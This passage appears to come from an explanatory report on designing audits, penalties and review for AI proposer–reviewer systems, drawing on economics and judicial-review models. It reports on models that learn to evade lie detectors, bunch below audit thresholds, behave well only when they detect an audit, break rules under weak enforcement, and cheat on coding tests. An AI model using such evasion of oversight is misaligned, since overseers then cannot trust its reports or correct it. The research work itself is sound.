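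Committing to a fixed inspection rate is sometimes worse than adjusting it. With a penalty of 1, the fixed-rate reviewer deters nothing, and the adjusting reviewer does much better. A fixed rate deters misbehaviour only if the rate and the penalty together outweigh the gain from it, and a principal who doesn't know that gain may set them too low.

This game describes a real system only if something makes the reviewer audit less. If developers freeze the reviewer's weights and let a random number generator choose which answers to audit, the audit rate can't drift. The drift arises when the reviewer trains alongside the proposer and each audit lowers the reviewer's own reward. People could also cause it if their organisation spends less on audits after a model has looked reliable for a while.

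Even in a system that fits the game, training may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose the aligned share rises slightly above half. Auditing then reduces the reviewer's reward, so it audits less. Once it audits fewer than half of the answers, misbehaviour earns the other model more reward than aligned behaviour, and the aligned share falls. Auditing then increases the reviewer's reward again, so it audits more, and the cycle can start over. Agarwal and colleagues show that the two models will not, in general, settle into the equilibrium.

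This principal most wants every answer to be aligned with no audits, but no fixed rewards make that an equilibrium as long as misbehaviour brings some gain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue for adaptive rewards. Models change gradually in training, so a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold both models near a state where neither would stay on its own.

### Adaptive rewards in a programming task

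Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder as both proposer and reviewer. At the start of each of 80 training rounds, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards. The proposer then trained on those rewards with the reviewer frozen, and then the reviewer trained with the proposer frozen. At the end of the round, the researchers ran both models on new problems and calculated the result's value to the principal. The controller used these values to choose the next set, favouring sets that had done well but still trying those with little data.

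Three other runs served for comparison. In the first, both models trained with a fixed reward for correctness alone. In the second, they trained with a fixed set of more detailed rewards, the default from which the researchers had built the controller's eight. In the third, the proposer trained alone for the same total number of steps.

With adaptive rewards, wrong attempts fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples on 200 held-out problems. They ended at 60.8% with the correctness reward, 59.8% with the default set and 62.2% when the proposer was trained alone. The proposer in the adaptive run also got a larger share of its attempts right, so it wasn't just declining problems at random.

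The controller had an advantage because it received the principal's value after each round, while the fixed rewards did not depend on that value. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finding a good set of rewards, rather than from changing them over time. The result for the default set counts against this explanation, because training with that set throughout barely reduced wrong attempts, even though the controller's final estimates placed it among the best of the eight.

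Agarwal and colleagues then gave the models 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark. The adaptive run's proposer made wrong attempts on 56.75% of them, compared with 84% for the correctness reward. But it declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. Given these rates, more than three-quarters of its attempts must still have been wrong.

The adaptive run did worse on LiveCodeBench than the original model without this training, when scored by the principal's own values. This principal puts a low value on declining, so declining too often lowers the score even when most attempts would have failed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in difficulty between the training problems and the new ones. The proposer had learned how often to decline on the training problems, and that rate was wrong for LiveCodeBench.

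The proposer trained alone received no reward for declining. When the researchers ran a version that rewarded declining, the model declined almost everything. This may be partly because abstaining is always rewarded, while an attempt at a hard problem usually fails. The collapse is also hard to reverse, because once every sample for a problem is an abstention, the update has no other response to reinforce.

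Each result comes from one training run. The gap of about 30 percentage points on the held-out problems is large, but the published margins of error account only for variation in which problems were chosen, and another run might produce a different gap. The experiment also changed many rewards at once, so it doesn't test the game's most surprising prediction, that a heavier penalty would reduce auditing and leave the proposer's behaviour unchanged.

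### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Wang and colleagues tested Becker's claim that only the expected penalty matters. They used the testbed in which they had measured rent, and trained the Qwen proposer against the Qwen reviewer. This time, they audited some of the answers. Unaudited answers received the reviewer's score, as before. Audited answers received the more reliable gold reward, minus a fine proportional to their rent. The fine excluded any rent below a tolerance that 90% of the starting model's answers met.

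Three audit schemes had the same expected fine, because the audit rate multiplied by the size of the fine was always 1. If Becker's account held for training, the three schemes should have worked equally well. Wang and colleagues measured the outcome by having judge models compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Audits | Share of answers audited | Size of fine | Judges preferred the trained model | Capture index |
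|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Gold reward without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| In between | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted at suspicious answers | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. Across the three schemes, the rate at which judges preferred the trained model rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a percentage point.

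The rare audits halved the capture index, the share of the score gain that is rent. But the answers were hardly better than with no audits, so the proposer had given up much of its inflated score without adding much quality.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. With audits at 2%, the worst fine left an answer 28.7 points behind the other answers to the same prompt. The largest gap was 7.5 points with audits at 20% and 1.3 points without audits. At 2%, a few unlucky answers therefore dominated the updates. Becker's theory assumes that offenders know the odds of being caught in advance, but a model in training has to learn them from a limited number of samples. The disadvantage of rare audits may be smaller under other algorithms, since some rescale rewards within each group and would shrink a very large fine.

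More audits also bring more of the gold reward into training, which would improve the answers even without fines. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran audits at a 5% rate without fines. These raised the judges' preference by 1.4 points over no audits, while the same audits with fines raised it by 4.3 points. Fines seem to matter more than the extra information at the 5% rate. They didn't run the same check at 20%, where the information would count for more.

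When Wang and colleagues penalised answer length, a visible feature, the results were worse than with no audits. Answers shrank to 152 tokens on average, and the judges preferred the trained model only 60.4% of the time.

### Audits that a proposer can predict

A principal with a limited budget might want to audit the most suspicious answers instead of choosing at random. Wang and colleagues' targeted scheme found these answers by adding a second reviewer from another model family. The scheme audited an answer whenever the first reviewer's score exceeded the second's by more than a threshold, which was set so that 5% of the starting model's answers would be audited.

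This scheme had the best result of any partial audit, but it used more audits than planned. The two reviewers disagreed more as the proposer changed, and the share of audited answers rose to 8.2%. For every thousand audits, the judges' preference rose by 0.26 points with targeting and 0.28 points with random selection at 5%. Targeting was therefore no more effective per audit, and the number of audits it required was harder to predict.

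When a fixed threshold triggers audits, the proposer can also avoid them by staying just below it. Economists have found that taxpayers' reported incomes bunch around points where the tax schedule changes, and that firms bunch just below the size at which enforcement becomes stricter. Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the gap between the two reviewers' scores. Just below the audit threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than a smooth curve would predict (95% interval 0.1% to 7.5%). With random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may be due to chance, since its interval ran from −0.2 to 7.6. Any evasion was also small, because the total number of audits rose.

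Random audits can fail too if the proposer can tell beforehand which answers will be audited. In the earlier example, a 30% audit rate with a penalty of 2 deterred all misbehaviour. If the proposer could recognise an audit before answering, it would do best to behave in those 30% of cases and misbehave in the other 70%. The principal would find nothing wrong in the audits and conclude that the penalty was working.

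According to a summary in *Blindfold* (2026), Gans and Holden's *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026) shows that random oversight deters a reward-maximising agent only if the agent can't learn before it acts whether an audit is coming. This condition is hard to meet with language models, because earlier work reviewed in *Truthgate* (2026) found that they can recognise evaluations and can behave differently when they believe someone is observing them.

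*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers another way uncertainty can help the principal, who hides from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned system may then reveal itself during a test that it mistakes for a real task. It may also behave well on a real task in case it is a test.

### When a lie detector sets the penalty

So far, the principal has chosen the chance of detection. When a trained detector inspects the proposals, that chance also depends on how the proposer writes, and the proposer can learn to write what the detector misses.

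Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied how penalising detected lies affects a model's honesty. Their detector reads a model's internal activity and flags probable lies. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. Simulated raters scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Cundy and Gleave then trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on the resulting preferences and measured how often they lied.

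If every lie ran the same risk of detection, models should be honest under Becker's arithmetic once the detector caught more than a third of lies, because the average lie would then be worth less than the truth. In the experiment, honesty required a much better detector. Models trained with reinforcement learning against detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies ended up lying more than 85% of the time. In one run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, the trained model lied 93% of the time. With a detector that caught 95%, the rate was 8%.

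The gap between one third and 70% probably arises because some lies are easier to detect than others. A detector's catch rate is an average over the lies in its test set. Training reinforces the lies that get through, so the proposer tells more of them and the detector's real catch rate falls. Cundy and Gleave found that the deceptive models evaded the detector used in their training almost every time.

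A stronger penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour also made honesty more likely. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty reduced lying towards zero, and weakening it raised undetected lies to about 90%. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty's strength made much less difference.

The other factor was the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, kept the rate of lying below 25% with realistic detectors. The model never generates its own answers during this training, so it has little chance to learn which lies the detector misses. The drawback is that methods that let a model explore generally train better models.

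A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. In these experiments, increasing the share of lies caught from about 68% to about 91% also increased the share of truthful answers wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 1%. That trade-off may be worthwhile here, because flagged answers went to a more careful rater. It would be less so if each false alarm carried a heavy penalty, since truthful answers would then be riskier to give.

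Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and a separate detector, not used in training, to check whether the model has adapted. They used one dataset and models that the developer had already trained to be honest. They are unsure what would happen with larger models, where detectors tend to be more accurate but the models may also learn the remaining gaps from fewer examples.

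### Penalties that appear only in the prompt

A deployed agent usually has fixed weights, so a penalty can affect its behaviour only through its prompt. Announcing a penalty may then have the opposite of the intended effect.

The best-known human example is a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000). After the centres introduced a fine for collecting children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to be on time and came to see the fine as the price of extra childcare.

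*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looks for this effect in twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt included an instruction to watch costs and an environmental rule requiring certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200.

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, from 83% to 62% in GLM 4.7 Flash, and by 4 to 12 percentage points in four other models. The other five stayed at 100%, but Okamoto and colleagues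 describe the effect as substantial in all twelve.

If a $2,400 fine is unlikely, its expected cost is less than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule, so a model that weighs the costs would break it. But such a model would also have broken the rule when there was no fine, and this one followed it. Something in the added text led the model to weigh the costs of a rule it had treated as a requirement. This may not have been the fine, because the same text also described enforcement as weak. Okamoto and colleagues always changed the size of the fine and the chance of an audit together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

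Cost doesn't fully explain the models' choices either. In another condition, the prompt said that certified suppliers were optional but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The certified supplier was clearly cheaper on average, and four models always chose it. Gemini 3 Flash chose it only 18% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 27%. Being allowed to ignore the rule seems to have mattered more to these two models' choices than the expected fine.

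Stating the rule plainly may work better than a penalty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding agents that had to pass tests while following a specification. Some models cheated by violating the specification to try to pass the tests. Adding one sentence that stated the rule stopped this cheating in every model, with or without pressure to succeed. Such a sentence works only if the model is inclined to follow instructions, and the result covers only one kind of cheating.

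Announcing an inspector can also change behaviour it was not meant to deter. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), coding agents shared a chat while working on tasks that included a test contradicting their instructions. Telling the agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Most of those posts pointed out the contradictory test, and several addressed "the team lead". The announcement probably made the chat look like an official place to report problems. Cheating also fell slightly in every condition, but this comparison was exploratory.

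## The court model: how review can rescue leaders from bad proposals

A penalty punishes whoever made a bad proposal but leaves the proposal in place. A judge who finds a government policy unjustified, by contrast, can strike it down, which restores the earlier policy, but usually can't fine the politicians who adopted it. Since the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer wrote about the problem in 1893, critics of judicial review have worried that it makes politicians careless, because they can rely on the courts to stop bad laws.

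*Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing* (Fox and Stephenson, 2011) models this worry mathematically. In the model, review can lead politicians to propose more bad policies or fewer. It can also leave voters worse off, even if the judge is unbiased and wants what the voters want.

### Why leaders posture without a judge

The model starts with a leader and a voter. The leader chooses between a normal policy, which keeps things as they are, and a bold one, such as price controls or a new surveillance programme. The bold policy is usually a mistake, but it is right in extraordinary circumstances. Circumstances are normal with probability *p*, which is more than one half. A competent leader can tell which circumstances apply, while an incompetent leader knows only *p*. The leader is competent with probability *q*, and the voter knows *q* but not whether the leader is competent.

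An earlier draft, Fox and Stephenson's *Judicial Review and Democratic Failure* (2010), illustrates this with the mayor of a small city. A company wants to build on a run-down part of the city centre and asks the mayor to force the residents to sell their land. Voters think this is usually a bad idea but accept it in rare cases, such as when a few owners are holding up a project that would benefit everyone. A competent mayor can recognise those cases.

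The leader wants the right policy as much as voters do, but also wants to be re-elected. Voters won't find out before the election whether the policy worked, so the leader's choice is their only evidence of competence. Suppose incompetent mayors always did the sensible thing and left the land alone. Only competent mayors would then force a sale, so voters would treat a forced sale as proof of competence, and an incompetent mayor could gain votes by forcing one. Fox and Stephenson call this posturing, and they write π for the probability that an incompetent leader does it.

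Posturing has a cost for the leader too, because the policy is probably wrong. The normal policy is right with probability *p* and the bold one with probability 1 − *p*, so posturing lowers the chance of a right policy by 2*p* − 1. If the leader puts weight α on policy and 1 − α on re-election, posturing pays when

*(1 − α) × gain in the chance of re-election > α × (2p − 1)*

The gain shrinks as posturing becomes more common, because a bold policy is then weaker evidence of competence. In equilibrium, incompetent leaders posture just often enough to make the two sides equal. If they care only about re-election, they choose the bold policy with probability 1 − *p*, exactly as often as competent leaders do, so voters learn nothing from the choice. If they care enough about policy, they never posture.

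### Two opposed effects of a judge

Fox and Stephenson then add a judge, who reviews any bold policy before it takes effect and before the election. The judge can uphold the policy or replace it with the normal one, but can't reward or penalise the leader. The judge wants the right policy and ignores the election. After studying the case, the judge assesses the circumstances correctly with probability γ. Fox and Stephenson assume that γ is less than *p*, so this assessment alone is never strong enough to justify a bold policy. The judge also needs the evidence from the leader's decision to propose it.

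If the judge always follows this assessment, an incompetent leader has less to lose by posturing, because the final policy is right whenever the judge is right, which has probability γ. Posturing therefore lowers the chance of a right policy from *p* to γ, instead of from *p* to 1 − *p*. The reduction is *p* − γ rather than 2*p* − 1, so with *p* at 0.8 and γ at 0.7, it is 0.1 rather than 0.6. Fox and Stephenson call this the bailout effect, and the rescue effect is based on it. Even a judge who struck down policies at random would produce some of it, by sometimes blocking a policy that was probably mistaken.

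The legitimation effect, by contrast, usually discourages posturing. Competent leaders propose a bold policy only when it is justified, so with these numbers the judge upholds 70% of their proposals, compared with 38% of those from incompetent leaders. A ruling against the policy therefore damages the leader's reputation, which reduces the electoral gain an incompetent leader can expect from posturing.

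Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much the leader cares about policy, because the bailout effect works only by reducing the policy harm that leaders expect from posturing. Fox and Stephenson's *On-line Appendix* (2011) gives two cases with *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.5 and a judge who is right 78.1% of the time. Review reduces posturing from 20% to 13.3% when leaders care only about re-election, but increases it from 12.0% to 13.0% when they put a weight of 0.2 on policy.

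The legitimation effect also depends on how reputation affects votes. Both cases assume that a leader's chance of re-election equals the voter's estimate that the leader is competent. If only leaders with near-perfect reputations are likely to win, review can increase the electoral gain from posturing. A favourable ruling might then win the election, while an unfavourable one does little harm because the leader would probably have lost anyway. In one such case in the appendix, review raises posturing from 10% to 12.4%. These leaders care only about re-election, so the bailout effect does not contribute to the increase. Fox and Stephenson acknowledge that there is little evidence on how rulings change public opinion of the politicians concerned.

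### Passive, active and strict review

The judge doesn't have to follow the assessment. Fox and Stephenson compare three ways of reviewing a bold policy:

| Type of review | What the judge does | Posturing, compared with no review | When the judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Always upholds the policy | The same | Posturing is rare |
| Active | Upholds or strikes according to the assessment | Higher or lower | Posturing is moderately common |
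| Strict | Always strikes the policy down | The same or higher | Posturing is very common |

Under strict review, the normal policy takes effect whatever the leader proposes, so posturing can't make policy worse. An incompetent leader can therefore consider only the election, and postures with probability 1 − *p*.

The judge's choice depends on how often incompetent leaders posture. If they rarely do, most bold proposals come from competent leaders who know that the policy is right, so the judge should uphold the policy even if the assessment is unfavourable. If posturing is very common, a bold proposal is such weak evidence that even a favourable assessment can't overcome the initial presumption against the policy. Between these extremes, the judge should follow the assessment.

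The judge moves from passive to active review, and from active to strict, when posturing passes these two levels:

*passive to active: q(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) × (1 − γ) ÷ (p − 1 + γ)*

*active to strict: q(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) × γ ÷ (p − γ)*

With *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.5 and γ at 0.7, active review becomes worthwhile once posturing exceeds 12%. The second formula gives a threshold of 140% for strict review, which posturing can't reach, so the judge would never use it. If only one leader in ten is competent, the thresholds fall to 1.3% and 15.6%. Strict review can then remain stable, because incompetent leaders respond to it by posturing 20% of the time, which is above the 15.6% needed to make it the judge's best choice.

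For a given amount of posturing, a judge who reasons this way can't make policy worse on average, because a judge with poor information defers to the leader. Review can therefore do harm only by changing how much leaders posture.

The leader and the judge each respond to what they expect the other to do, so some cases have more than one equilibrium. In others, no single type of review is stable. Active review can reduce posturing so much that the judge would do better to defer, but once the judge defers, posturing rises again and deference is no longer the better choice. In the only equilibrium, the judge unpredictably upholds some policies that look wrong and strikes down others. Fox and Stephenson suggest that this may partly explain why courts seem inconsistent, which critics often blame on carelessness.

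### A worked example

Suppose circumstances are normal with probability 0.8, half of leaders are competent, leaders put a weight of 0.3 on policy, and the judge is right 70% of the time. A leader's chance of re-election again equals the voter's estimate of the probability that the leader is competent.

| | No review | Active review |
|---|---|---|
| Policy cost of posturing | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Incompetent leaders who posture | 7.7% | 14.2% |
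| Final policies that are wrong | 12.3% | 13.7% |

Without review, a bold policy gives a leader a 72% chance of re-election and a normal policy gives 46%. The gain of 26 percentage points, multiplied by the weight of 0.7 on re-election, is 0.18. The policy loss of 0.6, multiplied by the weight of 0.3, is also 0.18, so the incompetent leader gains nothing by posturing more or less.

Now suppose active review begins while posturing is still at 7.7%. The bailout effect cuts the weighted policy cost from 0.18 to 0.03, while the legitimation effect cuts the weighted electoral gain only from 0.18 to about 0.14. Because the gain now exceeds the cost, posturing increases until the gain has also fallen to 0.03, which happens when posturing reaches 14.2%. At that level, leaders have a 41% chance of re-election if the judge strikes down their bold policy, 72% if the judge upholds it, and 48% if they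 chose the normal policy.

The increase of 1.4 percentage points in wrong policies has three parts:

| Change | Effect on wrong policies, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The judge strikes down incompetent leaders' bold policies | −1.9 |
| The judge strikes down competent leaders' bold policies, all of them correct | +3.0 |
| Incompetent leaders posture more | +0.3 |

Most of the policies the judge strikes down in the first row are wrong. Repairing them adds 2.2 points, but incompetent leaders sometimes choose the right bold policy by luck, and the judge's mistakes in those cases subtract 0.2 points. Competent leaders make most of the bold proposals, so the judge's 30% error rate loses more points among them than the repairs add.

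Without the extra posturing, which looks unimportant in this table, the judge would have no reason to review actively. When posturing is at 7.7%, a bold policy that looks wrong to the judge is still right 60% of the time, so the judge should uphold it. When posturing is at 14.2%, the figure falls to 46%, and the judge should strike the policy down.

The breakdown in the table also depends on the order of the calculation, which applies the judge's rulings first, at the old rate of posturing, and then adds the extra posturing. In the reverse order, extra posturing adds 1.9 points of error and active review removes 0.6, but the total is the same apart from rounding.

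Passive review is an equilibrium here as well. If leaders expect the judge to uphold everything, they posture 7.7% of the time, which is below the 12% at which active review becomes worthwhile. The judge then has no reason to intervene, and 12.3% of policies are wrong, the same share as without a judge. Fox and Stephenson's model doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur, but they suggest that it may depend on a country's legal culture.

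The judge would also prefer the passive equilibrium, but may not be able to bring it about. Once leaders expect active review, they posture 14.2% of the time. Upholding every bold policy would then make 14.3% of policies wrong, which is worse than continuing to review actively. The judge would need to convince leaders in advance that the court won't intervene. Fox and Stephenson think some doctrines under which courts refuse to hear certain kinds of case may be attempts to do this.

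### Better judges and worse policies

A more accurate judge can make policy worse because the judge stops deferring to leaders. Fox and Stephenson give an example in which leaders put a weight of 0.2 on policy and the other numbers are as in the worked example. If the judge's assessment is barely better than a coin toss, the judge defers and 13.6% of policies are wrong. If the assessment is right 70.1% of the time, the judge reviews actively and 13.7% are wrong. At 78.1%, the judge's accuracy more than makes up for leaders' extra posturing, and 12.3% are wrong.

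The harm at 70.1% is small, and the case is close to a boundary. Active review is the only equilibrium there, but passive review misses being one by about a hundredth of a percentage point of posturing. In the worked example, the active equilibrium does more damage than this, but the court could avoid it by being passive. These cases show that review by an unbiased judge can backfire, but not that it often does or that the damage is usually large.

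The benefit of review doesn't consistently rise or fall with how much leaders care about re-election. Leaders who care mainly about it posture the most without a judge, and the bailout effect encourages them only a little more because they care little about the harm to policy. Fox and Stephenson prove that review improves policy whenever leaders care little enough about policy, provided that electoral strength rises steadily with reputation and the share of competent leaders is neither very high nor very low. This can fail when only leaders with near-perfect reputations are likely to win. In the appendix's example, review raises the share of wrong policies from 7.2% to 7.3% if leaders care only about re-election, and has no effect if they put a weight of 0.4 on policy. Leaders who care enough about policy never posture even without a judge, so review can't improve their policies. Strict review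 would make those policies worse by preventing competent leaders from carrying out bold policies when they were needed.

Voters care not only about the quality of current policy but also about keeping competent leaders in office. In one of Fox and Stephenson's cases, where only a fifth of leaders are competent, strict review by the judge reduces the share of wrong policies from 23% to 20%. But incompetent leaders now propose bold policies exactly as often as competent ones, and the judge strikes down every bold policy, so voters learn nothing about whom to re-elect.

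### Charging for bold action instead of striking it down

The bailout effect arises because the judge can correct a policy but can't make it burdensome to propose. Fox and Stephenson remark in a footnote that a judge who could make bold action more burdensome could eliminate posturing. Stephenson (2008) had already argued in *The Price of Public Action* that courts can and often should do this. Instead of forbidding a constitutionally doubtful policy, a court can develop rules that make it more burdensome for the government to adopt. If the government adopts the policy anyway, that indicates it has a strong reason, which is useful when the government knows more than the court.

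The worked example shows why this could succeed. Suppose that incompetent leaders never posture, so voters treat any bold policy as proof of competence. Choosing one then raises a leader's chance of re-election from 44% to 100%. After weighting, this is worth 0.39 to an incompetent leader, who also loses 0.18 because the policy is probably wrong, so the net gain from posturing is 0.21. A competent leader who knows that bold action is needed gains the same 0.39 from the election and another 0.30 from getting the policy right, for a total of 0.69.

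If bold action reduces the leader's payoff by more than 0.21 but less than 0.69, only competent leaders will take it, and only when it is right. Incompetent leaders don't posture, so the judge doesn't have to strike anything down. The only remaining errors, 10% of all policies, come from incompetent leaders who keep the normal policy in extraordinary circumstances. Striking policies down can't achieve this, because it gives leaders who care about policy less to lose by posturing.

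Fox and Stephenson name two obstacles, calibrating the charge and credibly committing to it. If the charge is too low, some posturing remains, and if it is too high, competent leaders stop acting when they should. In the example, the acceptable range is wide, but the court would have to know how ambitious leaders are to find it. Commitment is difficult because when the charge works, the only bold policies left are justified ones. A judge who cares only about the case at hand has no reason to impose the charge on a policy that is almost certainly right, but incompetent leaders will start posturing again if they expect the judge to waive it.

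### Review after the policy has started

The judge in Fox and Stephenson's model rules before the policy takes effect, but many constitutional courts review laws that are already in force. Ward and Gabel extend the model to compare the two timings in *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing*. In their version, a policy runs for two periods, and the judge reviews it either before the first period or between the two.

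Later review weakens the bailout effect. A mistaken policy that the judge strikes down after the first period has already done half of its possible damage, and a leader who cares about policy bears part of that harm. Ward and Gabel prove that, if the judge follows the same strategy in both cases, later review never leads to more posturing than earlier review and often leads to less.

In the worked example, later review would eliminate the harmful equilibrium. If the leader's weight on policy is split equally between the two periods, the leader's average loss from posturing under active review is 0.35, halfway between 0.6 and 0.1. Incompetent leaders would then posture about 9.3% of the time. This is below the 12% needed for the judge to prefer active review, so the judge would defer. That leaves passive review as the only equilibrium, with 12.3% of policies wrong.

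The disadvantage of later review is that a bad policy runs unchecked during the first period. Later review is always worse for voters than review in advance if the judge uses strict review in both cases. It is also generally worse if leaders care only about re-election, because the early damage doesn't deter them. Ward and Gabel conclude that later review suits skilled legislatures whose members face term limits, while review in advance suits politicians who are preoccupied with the next election.

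If the judge ruled only after the election, the bailout effect would remain, but voters would have no ruling to learn from. Fox and Stephenson point out that review would then increase posturing, although leaders who care about their long-term reputation might still hold back.

### When striking a policy down is costly

Ward and Gabel's judge can end a policy after the first period without further loss. In practice, people and firms adapt to a policy once it is in force, and undoing it can be disruptive. Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta (2026) give the example of tariffs, or taxes on imports, in *Reversal Costs and Executive Overreach*. By the time a court rules, firms may have moved their supply chains, and the government may owe large refunds.

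In this model, a government chooses how aggressive a policy should be, and a court that would prefer no policy either upholds it or strikes it down. The model has no incompetent leaders and no voters to impress. Upholding the policy and striking it down both become worse for the court as the policy becomes more aggressive. If the harm from undoing the policy rises faster than the harm from leaving it in place, the court strikes down mild policies and upholds extreme ones.

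In an illustrative case, a policy of aggressiveness *a* gives the court a loss of 2*a*² if it upholds the policy and *a*⁴ if it strikes the policy down. The court therefore strikes down anything below about 1.41. If the government's ideal level is 1, it raises the policy to 1.41 to make reversal too disruptive. Both sides end up worse off than if the court had upheld the milder policy. The court's loss is 4 instead of 2, and the government has a more extreme policy than it wanted. The court can't prevent this by promising to uphold the milder policy, because it would do better to break the promise once the government had acted.

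A government whose ideal is below about 0.71 gives up, since 1.41 is too far from what it wants, and a government whose ideal is above 1.41 gets its preferred policy. Judicial review therefore leads to excessive policies only when the government's ideal lies between these two values. If the harm of a policy rises faster than the cost of undoing it, the court instead upholds mild policies and strikes down extreme ones, so governments moderate their plans. Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta expect this with surveillance laws, where harm may rise especially quickly as measures become more extreme.

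Early implementation restrains leaders in Ward and Gabel's model because they share the voter's aims and regret the early damage. In this model it encourages excess, because the government in the tariff example wants its policy to survive and the disruption gives the court a reason to leave the policy alone.

Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta recommend limiting what a government can do before the court rules. Courts could suspend disputed policies or decide cases faster, and governments could introduce policies in stages. Holding tariff payments in a separate account would make refunds easier. In their model, a complete suspension would solve the problem, because there would be nothing to undo and the court would be free to strike down any policy it disliked.

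Partial measures could make matters worse. If easier refunds cut the cost of reversal by 40%, the court would strike down anything below 1.83. The government whose ideal is 1 would then choose 1.83 instead of 1.41, because it still prefers 1.83 to having no policy. It would give up only if the cost fell by more than half, because the level needed to deter the court would then be so extreme that the government would rather have no policy.

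## Whether models take less care when a reviewer will fix their errors

Training can give a language model an incentive similar to the bailout effect, in which leaders risk less by adopting a bad policy because a judge may strike it down. If a developer lets a reviewer repair each draft and then rewards the proposer for the repaired version, a careless draft that the reviewer repairs earns as much reward as a careful one.

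Care here means anything that makes a first draft more likely to be right but uses resources, such as longer reasoning or an extra test. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), for example, treats the number of tokens a model spends as its effort, with diminishing returns. A reward that subtracts a little for every token penalises that effort.

### When care stops paying

Suppose the proposer earns 1 point for a correct final answer. Its draft is right with probability 0.6 if it takes no care and 0.9 if it does, but taking care loses it 0.1 points. With no reviewer, care raises the expected reward by 0.3 points before that deduction, so the proposer gains 0.2 points on average by taking care.

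Now add a reviewer that repairs a share *c* of wrong drafts and leaves right ones alone. If a draft is right with probability *p*, the final answer is right with probability

*p + (1 − p) × c = c + (1 − c) × p*

An improvement in the draft is therefore worth 1 − *c* times as much as before. In the example, the gain from care is 0.3 × (1 − *c*), which drops below 0.1 once the reviewer repairs more than two-thirds of errors.

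| Errors repaired (c) | Gain from care | Does the proposer take care? | Final quality | Final quality if the draft earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reviewer) | 0.30 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | No | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | No | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | No | 0.96 | 0.99 |

If the reviewer repairs 70% of errors instead of 60%, final quality falls from 0.96 to 0.88, which is worse than having no reviewer. Quality rises again as the reviewer improves further, but it doesn't get back to 0.96 until the reviewer repairs 90% of errors.

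The drop is sudden because the proposer either takes care or doesn't. If it could choose how much care to take, it would cut back gradually as the reviewer improved. If each extra unit of care removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, the proposer's additional errors exactly offset the reviewer's additional corrections, so a better reviewer leaves final quality unchanged until the proposer has stopped taking care altogether.

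Less care can be better for the principal. Suppose care takes 0.1 off the principal's return, as it does off the proposer's reward. When *c* is 0.7, a careless draft then yields the principal 0.88, and a careful one yields 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87. The rescue effect harms the principal when the training reward deducts more for care than the principal loses by it, or when repairs reduce the principal's return but not the proposer's reward. For example, if each repair takes 0.1 off the principal's return, the careful draft becomes the better choice, at 0.863 against 0.852, but the proposer still takes no care because its reward hasn't changed.

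A reviewer that spoils correct drafts further weakens the proposer's incentive to take care, because a correct draft may not stay correct. If the reviewer spoils a share *s* of them, the gain from care is multiplied by 1 − *c* − *s*. With *c* at 0.6 and *s* at 0.1, the gain is 0.09 and the proposer stops taking care. Final quality is then 0.78, compared with 0.87 if the proposer had kept taking care.

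The developer can remove the rescue effect by scoring the draft before the reviewer changes it. Care then raises the expected reward by 0.3 however good the reviewer is, and the reviewer's repairs still improve the final answer, as the last column of the table shows. When *c* is 0.8, care is still worthwhile if the draft's correctness makes up only part of the reward, as long as that part is more than a sixth and the final answer makes up the rest. Deducting more than a sixth of a point for each repair has the same effect. Either method can produce too much care if the reviewer is so good, and uses so few resources, that the principal would rather rely on it.

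### Models that weigh the cost of checking

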